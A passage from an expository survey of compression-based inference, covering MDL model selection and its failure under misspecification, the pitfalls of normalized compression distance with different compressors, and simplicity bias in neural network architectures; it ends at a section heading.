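Grünwald and Roos write that MDL has flourished in data mining since 2007, mostly as two-part codes. One example is Krimp, which looks for sets of items, such as products that shoppers buy together, whose joint occurrence helps to compress a database.

Which patterns are worth including depends on the vocabulary for stating them. Suppose that listing a pattern takes 30 bits and saves one bit for each basket that contains it. If 25 shoppers bought bread with butter and another 25 bought rolls with butter, listing either pattern takes more bits than it saves. Now suppose the language has a word for baked goods, and that "baked goods with butter" also saves one bit per basket, after counting the bits needed to specify bread or rolls. Listing this pattern takes 30 bits and saves 50, so the analyst finds a pattern they would have missed without that word.

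Compression can also select a direction of causation. Take data on people's health and sleep from ten countries. We can write the joint probabilities as the distribution of health times that of sleep given health, or as the distribution of sleep times that of health given sleep. Both give the same predictions, so fit can't decide between them. But suppose that the distribution of health varies between countries while the distribution of sleep given health stays the same. If a table for one variable takes 50 bits and a conditional table takes 100, the two descriptions compare as follows:

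| Description | Tables for one variable | Conditional tables | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health first, then sleep given health | 10 × 50 | 1 × 100 | 600 bits |
| Sleep first, then health given sleep | 10 × 50 | 10 × 100 | 1,500 bits |

*Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression* (Wendong, Buchholz and Schölkopf, 2025) develops this idea for data that don't show who intervened on what. Under its definition, health "algorithmically causes" sleep if the selected program contains a rule of the form "if health is x, then sleep is y" and no rule in the opposite direction.

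We can make program length computable by allowing only programs that produce a finite codebook, a list of codewords for a finite set of possible observations. We then measure program length on a restricted machine that can run such programs. The resulting finite codebook complexity is an upper bound on Kolmogorov complexity. On some of these machines, minimizing it provably favours causal descriptions that change as few mechanisms as possible between environments.

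The result depends on the choice of machine, which Wendong and colleagues list as the subjective part of their method. In the example, health comes first only because the language can store a table once and use it ten times. In a language that required the table to be written out again for each country, both descriptions would take 1,500 bits and the method would favor neither direction. Wendong and colleagues stress that algorithmic causation is a property of the selected program, not of the data's distribution. So a claim that better health would improve people's sleep needs further support, such as an experiment or an argument about why the countries differ.

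### When the class leaves out the truth

If the true distribution belongs to one of a finite number of models, the standard universal codes eventually select the smallest model that contains it, under fairly general conditions. Real data rarely come from any model on the list. Rissanen hoped that MDL would still work in that case, because a short code is useful whether or not the model is true. In *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, Grünwald and Langford construct an example in which MDL keeps choosing a bad model no matter how much data it gets.

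Suppose the task is to predict a label that is 0 or 1. One good classifier is wrong 20 percent of the time, and infinitely many bad classifiers are each wrong 35 percent of the time. The bad classifiers are always right on easy examples. On the "hard" examples, which make up 70 percent of the data, each is wrong half the time, independently of the others. MDL selects the classifier that minimizes the total number of bits needed to name it and list its errors.

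For m examples, listing the good classifier's errors takes about 0.72m bits. One of the first 2^(0.7m) bad classifiers is likely to label all 0.7m hard examples correctly by chance. Specifying that classifier takes about 0.7m bits, and it has no errors to list. With 10,000 examples, the totals are roughly 7,200 bits for the good classifier and 7,000 for the bad one. This gap grows with more data, although the bad classifier will still be wrong on 35 percent of new examples.

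The method fails because its probability model assumes that a classifier is equally likely to be wrong on every example, which isn't true of these bad classifiers. The largest gap in error rates that Grünwald and Langford prove possible is about 0.16, when the good classifier is wrong 20 percent of the time. The result also depends on the code for classifiers, which must describe the kth one in only about log2 k bits. If the descriptions were twice as long, the method would choose the good classifier in this example.

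The construction is artificial, but Grünwald and Roos cite later work that found similar behaviour in ordinary linear regression and on some real data sets. With a finite list of models, MDL eventually finds the best one, but it may choose very bad ones even with a fairly large sample.

One repair is to raise the likelihood to a power η, usually below 1, which in a two-part code means minimizing

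L(H) + η L(D|H)

With η = 0.9, the good classifier's total falls to about 6,500 bits, while the bad one's stays at about 7,000 because it has no errors to discount. Ordinary MDL can't learn η from the data, but Grünwald and van Ommen's Safe Bayesian algorithm can. They proposed it for Bayesian codes, and Grünwald and Roos think it should also work for MDL more generally. Grünwald and Langford discuss another repair for classification, which selects the classifier with the lowest upper bound on its error rate for new data. They prove that the selected classifier's error rate approaches the best available.

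Both repairs can select a model whose description isn't the shortest. Someone who uses them has a better reason to trust the predictions, but can no longer defend the model by saying it compresses the data best.

### Reporting the result

Analysts who report structure found with MDL should state the model class, the precision of the parameters, the code for naming models, and the universal code with its prior or luckiness function. They should also say which of these they fixed before seeing the data. They can then repeat the calculation with a few reasonable alternatives and give the winning model and its margin in bits for each. If the code lengths are approximations, they should say how large the error could be and which model it favours.

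The margin over a single distribution, such as the fair coin, is easy to interpret because a code fixed in advance saves k or more bits on fair tosses with probability at most 2^(-k). For the 600 heads, the smallest margin, 19 bits, gives a bound of about one in 500,000. For the 61 heads, the half-bit margin gives a bound of about 0.7, which is negligible evidence. An analyst who tries four codes and keeps the best should add 2 bits to identify it, which raises the mixture's total from 99.5 bits to 101.5, more than the fair coin's 100.

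A wrong class can produce a large and growing margin, so the report should also give the selected model's error rate on fresh data, next to those of its closest rivals. In Grünwald and Langford's example, this would expose the bad classifier, because its error rate would jump from zero to 35 percent. Where two structures have nearly equal code lengths, the report should describe both and what they have in common. For the high-school friendships, this would mean printing both divisions and marking which students are together in both.

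## Choosing a compressor for similarity and clustering

People also look for structure without writing down a statistical model. They run files through an ordinary compressor such as gzip, count two files as similar if compressing them together takes less space than compressing them separately, and group them accordingly. The compressor then serves as both the model class and the code, which its designers chose, usually for speed and file size rather than for measuring similarity.

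### From information distance to compressed files

Let K(x|y) be the length of the shortest program that outputs x given y. The information distance between x and y is the larger of K(x|y) and K(y|x), so two files are close if short programs can produce each from the other.

Long files need a correction. Cilibrasi and Vitányi (2005), in *Clustering by Compression*, point out that two genomes of 18,000 letters that differ in 9,000 places are very different, while two genomes of three billion letters with the same number of differences are nearly identical. Dividing by the larger complexity gives the normalized information distance, which runs from 0 to 1:

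NID(x, y) = max{K(x|y), K(y|x)} / max{K(x), K(y)}

Since no program can compute K, a practical version needs a substitute. Up to a logarithmic term, K(y|x) equals K(xy) − K(x), where xy is the two files joined end to end. We can therefore rewrite the numerator as K(xy) − min{K(x), K(y)} and replace each K with C, the size of the compressed file. The result is the normalized compression distance (NCD):

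NCD(x, y) = [C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}] / max{C(x), C(y)}

If x compresses to 40 KB, y to 50 KB and the two together to 60 KB, their distance is (60 − 40)/50 = 0.4. *Detecting Malware with Information Complexity* (2015) considers using plain file size for C, which puts every file at distance 1 from every file, including itself. All the information in the distance therefore comes from what the compressor shortens, and *Normalized Information Distance* (2008) describes NCD as a family of distances, one for each compressor.

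The exact formula matters less than the choice of compressor. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas, 2026) shows that several rival formulas differ from NCD only in what they divide by, which helps explain why they give very similar results in experiments.

### What the universality claim assumes

The normalized information distance is universal in the following sense. If two long files are close according to any computable distance from a broad class, they are also close according to this one. It would therefore pick up a shared author, a shared rhythm or a shared ancestor without anyone having to say which to look for. (It still depends on a reference machine, through the additive constant.)

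To carry some of this over to real compressors, Cilibrasi and Vitányi define a "normal" compressor by four conditions, which have to hold up to a term of order log n for files of n bits:

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C(xx) = C(x) | A second copy of a file costs nothing |
| C(xy) ≥ C(x) | Adding a file never saves space |
| C(xy) = C(yx) | The order of the files doesn't matter |
| C(xy) + C(z) ≤ C(xz) + C(yz) | Going through a third file is never a shortcut |

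They prove that with a normal compressor, NCD behaves like a distance, apart from small errors. Universality needs more than this. For any computable similarity distance d, their theorem states that

NCD(x, y) ≤ d(x, y) + (a + constant)/k

where k is the size in bits of the larger compressed file, and a is a limit on how far C(xy) exceeds the true complexity K(xy). If the compressor comes within 1,000 bits of the ideal and k is 100,000, the error is around 0.01. But nobody can compute K(xy), so in general nobody can check how large a is.

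It can be very large. Let x be the first million binary digits of π and y the next million. A short program can print both, but an ordinary compressor can't shorten either. So a is about two million bits, k is about one million, and the theorem's error bound is 2, on a scale whose maximum is 1.

Cilibrasi and Vitányi acknowledge a gap between their theory and practice. For files of a fixed length, they note, even the ideal distance is universal only for features that a short program can compute. They also note that a better compressor might in principle give a worse NCD, because the three compressed lengths in its formula needn't improve equally. They support the method mostly with experiments. It grouped 24 species as biologists do, and it separated 36 pieces of music into pop, jazz and classical with six out of place.

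They describe the method as free of background knowledge, which is true of the formula but less true of the files. They had removed the names of composers and pieces from the music files, which were in MIDI format. MIDI lists the notes, so choosing it already meant treating music as consisting of notes. *On Normalized Compression Distance and Large Malware* (2015) points out that music studies used MIDI rather than MP3 files, which are more common and much larger.

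### When a file is far from itself

gzip often fails to detect an exact repetition, which Cilibrasi and Vitányi expected any reasonable compressor to do. It saves space by replacing a passage with a pointer to an earlier copy, but it searches only the previous 32 KB. Suppose gzip shrinks a 100 KB file to 60 KB. If we double the file, each passage in the second half has its copy 100 KB earlier, beyond the 32 KB limit, so the doubled file compresses to about 120 KB. The distance of the file from itself is then (120 − 60)/60 = 1, the same as for two unrelated files. A compressor with a large enough window shrinks the doubled file to little more than 60 KB and gives a distance near 0.

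Cebrián Ramos, Alfonseca and Ortega de la Puente (2005), in *Common Pitfalls Using the Normalized Compression Distance*, measured this effect by taking increasingly long opening segments of files from a standard test collection and computing each segment's distance from itself. They tested gzip; bzip2, which sorts the data in large blocks before coding them; and PPMZ, which predicts each character from the ones just before it.

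| Compressor | Self-distance within its limit | Self-distance beyond it | Limit on the two files combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 0 to 0.1 | 0.9, rising to 1 | 64 KB |
| bzip2, best setting | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.25 to 0.9 | 900 KB |
| PPMZ | 0 to about 0.1 | – | none |

On its fast setting, bzip2 uses 100 KB blocks, which lowers its size limit. Even within that limit, the distance computed with bzip2 between a file and itself is at least 0.2, so bzip2 doesn't meet the first condition for a normal compressor.

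The problem is easy to run into. *Clustering with Compression for the Historian* used gzip and bzip2 to compare decades of an archive guide, because Python includes both. The results were confusing, and the search for an explanation led to the paper on pitfalls.

A 64 KB limit is too high for two different files. Suppose x and y are each 30 KB long and compress to 10 KB, and the same 15 KB passage appears at the start of x and the end of y. The passage accounts for 5 KB of each compressed file. In xy, the two copies start 45 KB apart, so gzip misses the repetition, C(xy) is 20 KB, and the distance is 1. In yx, the copies are next to each other, so C(yx) is about 15 KB and the distance is about 0.5. Each file is still close to itself, because when it is doubled the second copy starts only 30 KB after the first. Hurwitz and colleagues give the safer rule that the joined files should fit inside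 the window, which for gzip means 32 KB in total.

A compressor can fail even on small files. *Information Distance* (2012) reports self-distances for mitochondrial DNA of 0.002 to 0.006 with PPMZ but 0.5 to 1 with gzip, although these genomes have fewer than 20,000 letters and would fit in gzip's window at one byte per letter. Gzip was adequate for books in the same paper, so a compressor that works on one kind of data still needs testing on another.

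### Different compressors, different neighbours

Compressors that pass these tests can still give different results about which files are alike. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used NCD to compare the writing of 38 language models and find out whether models that write differently also make different mistakes. A second model is a poor check on the first if both fail together. Their compressor was PPMd, a relative of PPMZ. They adjusted each distance using the distance measured after shuffling the bytes of the responses, so that similar character frequencies alone wouldn't count as similarity.

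Pairs of models further apart on this measure were less likely to share wrong answers on ten other benchmarks. After controlling for the models' ability and for similarity of meaning, the average rank correlation was −0.216 (95 percent interval −0.309 to −0.122). The estimate was negative on all ten benchmarks, but its interval excluded zero on only four.

To check the compressor, Tieman and Markou used three other compressors to recompute the unadjusted distances for 120 pairs of models. LZMA belongs to the same family as gzip, while CTW (context tree weighting) and PPMd both predict each byte from the bytes before it.

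| Compressor | Rank correlation with PPMd | Mean distance | Share of distances at 0.95 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPMd | – | 0.787 | 2.8% |
| gzip | 0.958 | 0.769 | 0.7% |
| LZMA | 0.918 | 0.672 | 0.0% |
| CTW | 0.884 | 0.932 | 38.1% |

The broad ranking stays the same with every compressor, but the distances change, so a threshold such as "similar if below 0.7" is meaningful only if the compressor is named. The ranking is also less stable than a correlation of 0.884 may suggest. If the distances are roughly normally distributed, about one in seven judgments that one pair is closer than another would change between PPMd and CTW. Tieman and Markou obtained their main result with PPMd and didn't repeat it with the other compressors.

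They also ran an experiment that helps to explain the disagreement. They generated pairs of artificial sequences that shared exact phrases, statistics (how likely each byte is to follow the one before), both, or neither, and measured how much each kind of sharing helped each compressor, as a fraction of the compressed size. Shared statistics helped PPMd by 0.128 but the others by only 0.034 to 0.043. The benefit also depended on length. At 1,302 bytes, it was 0.162 for PPMd and 0.016 for CTW, while at 4,000 bytes it was about equal for the two compressors.

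Gzip mostly measures copying, while PPMd also detects something like style. Gzip therefore suits a teacher looking for plagiarism, and PPMd may suit someone trying to identify an author. Neither measures similarity in general. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part II* (2010) calls classification by compression a black box, because users don't know which features it groups texts by and can't expect to find out by studying the compressor's computation.

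Some researchers now use this freedom deliberately. Granados, Koroutchev and Rodríguez (2025) found that a compressor with an adjustable context length, the number of preceding symbols it considers, helps show what kind of structure a set of texts has. *Context Steering* (2025) goes further and shapes the distances to emphasize whatever distinguishes the classes a user cares about. This is a sensible way to build a classifier, but the resulting clusters can't serve as evidence that the classes were already in the data.

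### Language models as compressors

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next symbol. These probabilities convert into code lengths, so the model can be used to calculate the compressed lengths C in NCD. According to Hurwitz and colleagues, as of September 2026, gzip compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to about 323 MB, while the best entry on a long-running benchmark, which uses neural networks, compressed it to about 97 MB.

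Those totals include the size of the program. NCD doesn't count the program, which hardly matters for gzip but does for a language model. A model with seven billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 14 GB, most of it shaped by the training text. The additive constant between such a compressor and gzip could be far larger than the files being compared, so the invariance theorem gives no useful guarantee that the two compressors will produce similar distances.

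Suppose two letters each contain 1,000 bits of their own material and the same long speech from *Hamlet*. A compressor that wasn't trained on the speech might use 5,000 bits to encode it the first time and almost none the second. Each letter then compresses to 6,000 bits and the pair to 7,000, so their distance is 1,000/6,000, or about 0.17. A language model that has memorized the speech might need only 50 bits to identify it. Each letter then compresses to 1,050 bits and the pair to at least 2,050, so the distance is at least 0.95. The shared speech barely lowers the distance in this case because it was in the model's training data.

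Training can also increase the measured similarity between files. The same Serbian text in Cyrillic and in Latin letters has hardly any strings in common, so gzip treats the two versions as unrelated. A model trained on both alphabets could use the first version to predict the second.

The model is what Ebtekar and colleagues call the learner's library, and a model trained on other text may give different clusters. Someone who knows *Hamlet* might say that the two letters have little in common beyond a famous quotation.

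Hurwitz and colleagues warn that language models compress text well but give unpredictable results in NCD-based classification. They think this is probably because two documents joined together look unlike anything in the training data, which makes it harder for the model to use what the documents share. If so, a compressor can be far better than gzip on single files and still be a poor choice for NCD, which also depends on how well it compresses the joined file.

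### Why a perfect compressor wouldn't be enough

In *Interpretable Measures of Conceptual Similarity by Complexity-Constrained Descriptive Auto-Encoding* (2024), Achille, Ver Steeg and colleagues wanted a measure of similarity that could help in copyright disputes over images. They argue that NCD fails at this even with an ideal compressor, because NCD counts noise as information.

Their example is one ink print on two sheets of paper. Most people would call the two pictures the same, but the grain of the paper differs, and NCD with a modern image compressor puts them at 97.1 percent of the maximum distance. The reason is simple arithmetic. Let S be the bits needed for the shared picture and N the bits for the noise in each copy. One copy costs S + N and both together cost S + 2N, so

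NCD = N / (S + N)

With S = 10,000 and a tenth of a bit of noise per pixel, the distance between two photographs of the same thing is 0.5 at 100,000 pixels and 0.99 at 10 million, so using a higher-resolution camera increases the distance.

Clustering is still possible, because two unrelated pictures would be at distance 1 and the copies are at 0.99. But the grouping now depends on a gap of 0.01, which is smaller than the errors of most real compressors. Cilibrasi and Vitányi report that distances in their experiments often lay between 0.85 and 1.2, so they needed a sensitive clustering method.

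A two-part description separates an image's structure from its noise, so images can be compared by structure alone. Achille and colleagues prove, in outline, that this comparison fails if the model class is too rich. Suppose the class includes the hypothesis "search through all hypotheses and use whichever describes this image best". This hypothesis is short, and apart from the bits needed to state the search, it describes every image about as well as that image's own best hypothesis. It therefore counts as the structure of nearly every image, and the distance between any two of these images is zero. The same problem arose when the reference machine's own interpreter counted as a model of a string.

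They conclude that no notion of conceptual similarity is canonical, and that one has to restrict the class of programs to get a useful answer. The proof rules out "all possible programs" as a neutral default, but it doesn't show that all restricted classes are equally good. Someone might have a strong reason to prefer one. That reason would have to come from the purpose of the comparison or from facts about the data, since compression alone favours the class that makes everything alike.

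Achille and colleagues compare images using descriptions in English. A language model determines each description's length in bits, and a description is good if it makes the image probable. For each permitted length, they find good descriptions of each image and measure how much worse each image's descriptions fit the other image. For example, describing the car as an Italian brand fits a red Fiat and a red Ferrari equally well. With more bits available, the best descriptions become "Red Fiat 500 car" and "A Ferrari", which each fit the other image less well. The more bits it takes for this difference to appear, and the more slowly it then grows, the more similar the images are. Short sentences cannot include details like the grain of the paper, so noise has little effect on the comparison.

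On a benchmark of image pairs, the results had a rank correlation of 0.81 with human ratings, compared with 0.72 for CLIP, a widely used model trained to match images with captions. But an earlier method based on the same language model did just as well, so the benchmark doesn't show that varying the length of the description helps.

Achille and colleagues also show that changing the model's instruction is enough to change which images are most similar. They compare a photograph of Notre-Dame, a pointillist painting of Notre-Dame, and a pointillist painting of a boat on the Seine. The two pictures of Notre-Dame are closest when the model is told to describe content, and the two paintings are closest when it is told to describe style. The researchers regard this as a useful option, and it is, as long as the instruction is reported with the clusters.

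### Testing a compressor before trusting its clusters

The first check is to compute the self-distance, NCD(x, x), for every file rather than a sample, because the largest files are the most likely to fail. No single threshold works for every data set, because the self-distances have to be small compared with the differences between distances that determine the clusters. A self-distance of 0.1 may be harmless in one data set but make the clusters unreliable in another.

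The next check is to compute each distance in both orders. A large difference between C(xy) and C(yx) usually means that the compressor finds shared material only when the copies are close together, as with the two 30 KB files.

The next step is to cut the files to a range of lengths and repeat both tests. Planting the same passage at the start of one file and the end of another also helps, by showing the length at which the compressor no longer matches the two copies. If distances between different files rise with length, self-distance helps to find the cause. It rises too if the window is too small, but stays near zero if the cause is noise, because an exact copy repeats the noise as well. A larger window won't help with noise.

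The next step is to repeat the whole analysis with compressors from different families, such as LZMA, bzip2 and a PPM compressor. Agreement between gzip and LZMA is weaker evidence than agreement across families, because both replace repeated phrases with pointers to earlier copies. If the compressors include a language model, it is better to use at least two with different training data, and to check whether any of them has memorized some of the files.

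The final check is on the clusters themselves. Cilibrasi and Vitányi build a tree by looking at every group of four files. Four files can be split into two pairs in three ways, and a tree whose branching points each join three branches agrees with exactly one of these splits. They score a tree from 0 to 1 by how well its splits match the distances, and found that repeated runs on the same distances gave the same or almost the same tree. A high score and stable runs show that the tree fits the distances, but a bad compressor can produce bad distances that still fit a tree well.

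To test the compressor, one can build a tree with each compressor and count the groups of four files on which the trees agree. With 24 files there are 10,626 such groups, and two unrelated trees would agree on about a third of them by chance. Leaving out a few files at a time and rebuilding the trees shows which branches depend on particular files.

A tree that matches accepted groupings overall can still be unreliable on a disputed branch. Cilibrasi and Vitányi argue that because their method reproduces groupings biologists already accept, it can support one side where biologists disagree, such as on whether the egg-laying mammals are closest to the marsupials. But biologists tend to disagree about branches where the differences are small, and a change of compressor is most likely to alter those same branches. A disputed branch therefore needs its own check under every compressor that passed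 the earlier tests. If it appears under some and not others, the distances haven't settled the dispute.

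## Treating a neural network architecture as a description language

A neural network learns some patterns far more easily than others, so we can ask which descriptions are short for it. We can ask this even though a network doesn't come with a code written out in full, the way gzip and PPMd do.

A network passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and applies a fixed curve, called the activation function, to the sum. The architecture is the part that stays fixed, including the number of layers, the connections between units and the activation function. The weights and any other adjustable numbers are the parameters. Once they have values, the network computes one function from inputs to outputs.

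In the analogy with a universal machine, the architecture is the machine, the parameters are the program and the function is the output. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) calls the rule that takes parameters to functions the parameter-function map. Feeding coin tosses to a universal machine gives each output a probability, and drawing a network's parameters at random likewise gives each function f a probability P(f), the share of draws that produce it. The code length of f for that architecture is then -log2 P(f).

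### A network small enough to work out by hand

Take a single unit with two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is above zero, and 0 otherwise. We draw both weights from the same bell curve centred on zero.

| Function | Weights that produce it | Probability | Code length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | Both negative | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| A or B | Both positive | 1/4 | 2 bits |
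| A | A's positive, B's negative but smaller in size | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| B | B's positive, A's negative but smaller in size | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| A without B | A's positive, B's negative and larger in size | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| B without A | B's positive, A's negative and larger in size | 1/8 | 3 bits |

No choice of weights gives "A and B", so this language cannot describe it, even though it is as short as "A or B" in English. A unit that could also add an adjustable constant to its sum could compute it. The distribution of the weights also matters, because if we drew only positive weights, the unit would always compute "A or B".

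The six functions output 1 for zero, one, two or three of the four possible inputs, and each of these counts has a total probability of 1/4. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2019 proof that every possible count of 1s is also equally likely for a unit of this kind with more inputs. Far fewer functions are nearly constant than have a balanced mix of 0s and 1s, so a nearly constant function is much more probable on average. Even one unit with random weights is therefore biased towards certain simple functions.

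### A limit on the probability of complex functions

Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a general version of this bias for many maps, which are rules that turn inputs into outputs. Given the map and the number of inputs, a short program can run the map on every input and record the fraction P(x) that produce each output x. It can then build a prefix code in which x gets about -log2 P(x) bits. Anyone who has the map can therefore describe x in that many bits plus a constant.

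If the map itself has a short description, having it in advance saves few bits, so the complexity of x given the map is close to K(x). Dingle and colleagues then replace K(x) with an estimate K̃(x) from a compressor. This gives

P(x) ≲ 2^(-aK̃(x) - b)

They state five conditions. The map must have a short description compared with its outputs, many more inputs than outputs, and a large number of outputs. It can't be linear, because a linear map doesn't favour any output. It also shouldn't produce many outputs like the digits of π, which a short program can generate but which look random to a compressor. The step from K to K̃ is an assumption, which they tested on examples such as RNA folding and a model of financial trading.

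The numbers a and b are the same for every output of a map, but they differ between maps and between ways of estimating complexity. For instance, if all of a compressor's output lengths doubled, a would halve. Dingle and colleagues estimate a as log2 of the number of outputs, divided by the largest value of K̃. They set b to zero unless a sample suggests otherwise. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* (2025) notes that a little sampling is usually enough to fit both.

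For example, a Boolean function of seven inputs is a table of 128 outputs, so there are 2^128 such functions. The largest estimated complexity that Mingard and colleagues observed was 179, which makes the constant a about 128/179, or 0.72. If b is zero, a constant function, whose estimated complexity is 7, could have a probability of up to about 3 percent. For a function of complexity 179, the limit is 2^(-128), which is the average probability over all functions.

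Requiring the map to be short serves the same purpose as excluding U_bad, the universal machine with a million random bits built in. Dingle and colleagues compared two maps based on 32 × 32 matrices. In both, more than half of the inputs produced fewer than 0.1 percent of the outputs. These frequent outputs were simple when the matrix had a short description, but not when its entries were random. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) explains that a sufficiently complex map could give any output any probability.

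The formula also sets only an upper limit. As Valle-Pérez and colleagues point out, it describes the form a bias would take but doesn't prove that a map is biased. It also allows simple outputs to be improbable, and *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) even treats an abundance of such outputs as a typical sign of this kind of bias. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2020) adds that outputs far below the limit come from unusually simple inputs. There are few such inputs, so these outputs can't have much probability in total.

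So if a network meets the conditions, a function that the compressor can't shorten can't have a high probability. Two functions that compress to the same length can still have very different probabilities, and those probabilities depend on the architecture.

### Weakening the bias on purpose

Valle-Pérez and colleagues found in 2018 that networks with random parameters favour simple functions, and argued that this explains why large networks predict well on new data. But nobody could change this bias towards simple functions much, so some other property of the networks might have explained their good predictions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues found a way to change the bias in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025).

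They used networks with seven binary inputs, ten layers of 40 units and the S-shaped activation function tanh. These networks can express all 2^128 binary functions of the inputs. They drew the parameters at random 100 million times and wrote each resulting function as a string of 128 bits, one output for each input in numerical order. They measured each string's complexity with a Lempel-Ziv measure, which counts the distinct patterns found when a compressor processes the string.

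They varied σ_w, the typical size of the random weights. When the weights are small, two inputs that differ in one bit lead to similar activity in every layer. When the weights are large, in what is called the chaotic regime, the difference grows from layer to layer until the two outputs are almost unrelated. In the limit of infinitely large weights and infinitely many layers, all functions become equally likely. With ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, changing σ_w hardly affected the bias.

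With σ_w at 1, P(f) fell roughly as 2^(-K). The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so the two effects cancelled and every level of complexity was about equally likely. With σ_w at 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but there were so many complex functions that a random network almost always computed one of them.

A small change in the exponent is enough to cause this. If P(f) falls as 2^(-0.9K), the total probability of functions with complexity K grows as 2^(0.1K). Together, functions of complexity 150 are then about a thousand times as likely as functions of complexity 50.

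Mingard and colleagues next trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs, adjusting the parameters step by step to reduce errors, and tested them on the other 64. There are 2^64 functions that fit all the training examples, and picking one at random does no better than guessing on the test inputs. For simple targets, the networks with σ_w at 1 made far fewer errors than those with σ_w at 8. Both did badly on very complex targets. With σ_w at 1, the function that training found most often was typically simpler than the target, while with σ_w at 8 it was typically more complex.

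Bayes' rule explains most of this. A function that is wrong on a share ε of inputs fits m random examples with probability about (1 - ε)^m. If it is wrong on 10 percent of inputs, for example, it fits 64 examples about once in 850 tries. Mingard and colleagues multiplied probabilities of this kind by the share of random networks at each level of complexity. The result closely matched the complexities of the functions that training found, though the calculation did not use any information about how training works.

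They also trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Errors on new images rose as larger weights or more layers pushed the networks further into the chaotic regime. This supports the explanation, but these networks are too large for the full calculation, so the researchers used a different measure of complexity, based on how many images lie close to a boundary between two answers.

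The journal's *Peer Review File* records a sharp disagreement about how far these results extend. One reviewer called the seven-input setting extremely unrealistic and thought the title should be limited to small networks of this type. Mingard and colleagues replied that they had obtained very similar results in the limit of infinitely wide layers, and compared their setting to the simplified models that physicists use to study magnets. Their reply is a good answer to the complaint about width, but it doesn't cover architectures with different designs, such as the transformers behind current language models. In the published paper, they attribute much of the recent progress of such models to other biases.

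The experiment shows that the architecture alone doesn't determine the code lengths. Changing only the size of the initial weights produced a different description language, in which simple functions were no longer easy to learn.

### Two patterns that compress equally well

The preprint by Mingard and colleagues also directly compares a compressor's language with a network's. They took two functions of five binary inputs. One function's outputs repeat the block 0011 eight times, and the other's repeat 1001 eight times. A compressor assigns both strings very low complexity.

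The networks with σ_w = 1 learned the first function well. The second function never appeared in 100 million random draws, so its code length is probably at least 25 bits. The trained networks predicted it less well.

The first function copies the fourth input and ignores the rest. The second outputs 1 when the last two inputs are equal. If the outputs are listed in numerical order of the inputs, a compressor can describe either function as a short block with an instruction to repeat it. But to compute the second function, a network has to combine two inputs, neither of which helps on its own.

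Architectures can differ in specific ways, such as whether they depend on which pixels in an image are neighbours. Suppose a network connects every pixel to every unit in its first layer, with independent random initial weights. If we shuffle the pixels of every image in a data set in the same way, this network will learn the shuffled images as well as the originals, because it has no information about which pixels are neighbours. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so it depends on neighbouring pixels staying together and will usually do worse on the shuffled images.

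In *Neural Redshift: Random Networks are not Random Functions* (2024), Damien Teney and colleagues studied untrained networks with many combinations of components. They found that whether a network is biased towards simple functions depends on components such as ReLU activations, layer normalization (which rescales the activity in a layer) and residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output). With other components, they could build networks biased towards almost any level of complexity.

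*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, a 2025 paper from Teney's group, used an algorithm to search for the best activation function for each task. For images, the result was close to the usual choices. For tabular data and some other tasks, activation functions that favour more complex functions did better. The success of the usual choices with images therefore isn't evidence that their measure of simplicity is right for all kinds of data.

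### Parity

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string has an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. One can compute it by reading the string from left to right and keeping track of a single bit, which flips at every 1. A recurrent network processes its input one item at a time and carries a state forward, so it can express this rule with a few parameters that work for strings of any length.

By another standard, parity is as complex as a function can be. The sensitivity of a function is the number of single-bit changes to the input that alter the output, averaged over all inputs. Changing any bit changes the parity, so no function has higher sensitivity. The two standards rank functions of seven bits very differently:

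| Function | States a left-to-right rule needs | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Parity | 2 | 7 |
| Copy the first bit | 3 | 1 |
| Majority of the bits | 5 | 2.2 |

Transformers are closer to the second standard. They take in a whole string at once and combine information from different positions by weighted averaging. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel, Kanade and Blunsom, 2022) compared them with LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network. Transformers favoured functions with low sensitivity more strongly than LSTMs did, both with random parameters and after training. This helped them learn functions that depend on only a few of the input bits. They learned these almost perfectly even when some training labels were wrong, whereas the LSTMs also fitted the wrong labels.

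Hahn and Rofin proposed an explanation in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024). In a plain average over 1,000 positions, changing one bit moves the result by only 0.001, but computing parity requires the output to flip. A transformer can do this only with finely adjusted parameters. Hahn and Rofin prove that such solutions are isolated in parameter space, so small changes to the parameters destroy them. Few random settings come close to such a solution, so parity has a long code length for this architecture.

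The task becomes much easier if the transformer is allowed to write down the running parity after each bit, because each step then depends on only two bits, the previous result and the next input. The form in which a network gives its answer is therefore also part of the description language.

The fully connected networks in the preprint by Mingard and colleagues also had trouble with parity. When trained on 16 five-bit inputs, they did worse than random guessing on the remaining inputs. A plausible reason is that these networks tend to give similar inputs the same output, whereas changing any one bit of an input reverses its parity. When trained on 100 of the 128 seven-bit inputs, the networks did learn parity, so enough data overcame the bias in this case.

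Training may also miss a rule that is short in the architecture's language. Parity has a short description as a recurrent network, but step-by-step training may not find it when the strings are long, because getting one part of the rule right does little to reduce the errors.

### Do all architectures favour low Kolmogorov complexity?

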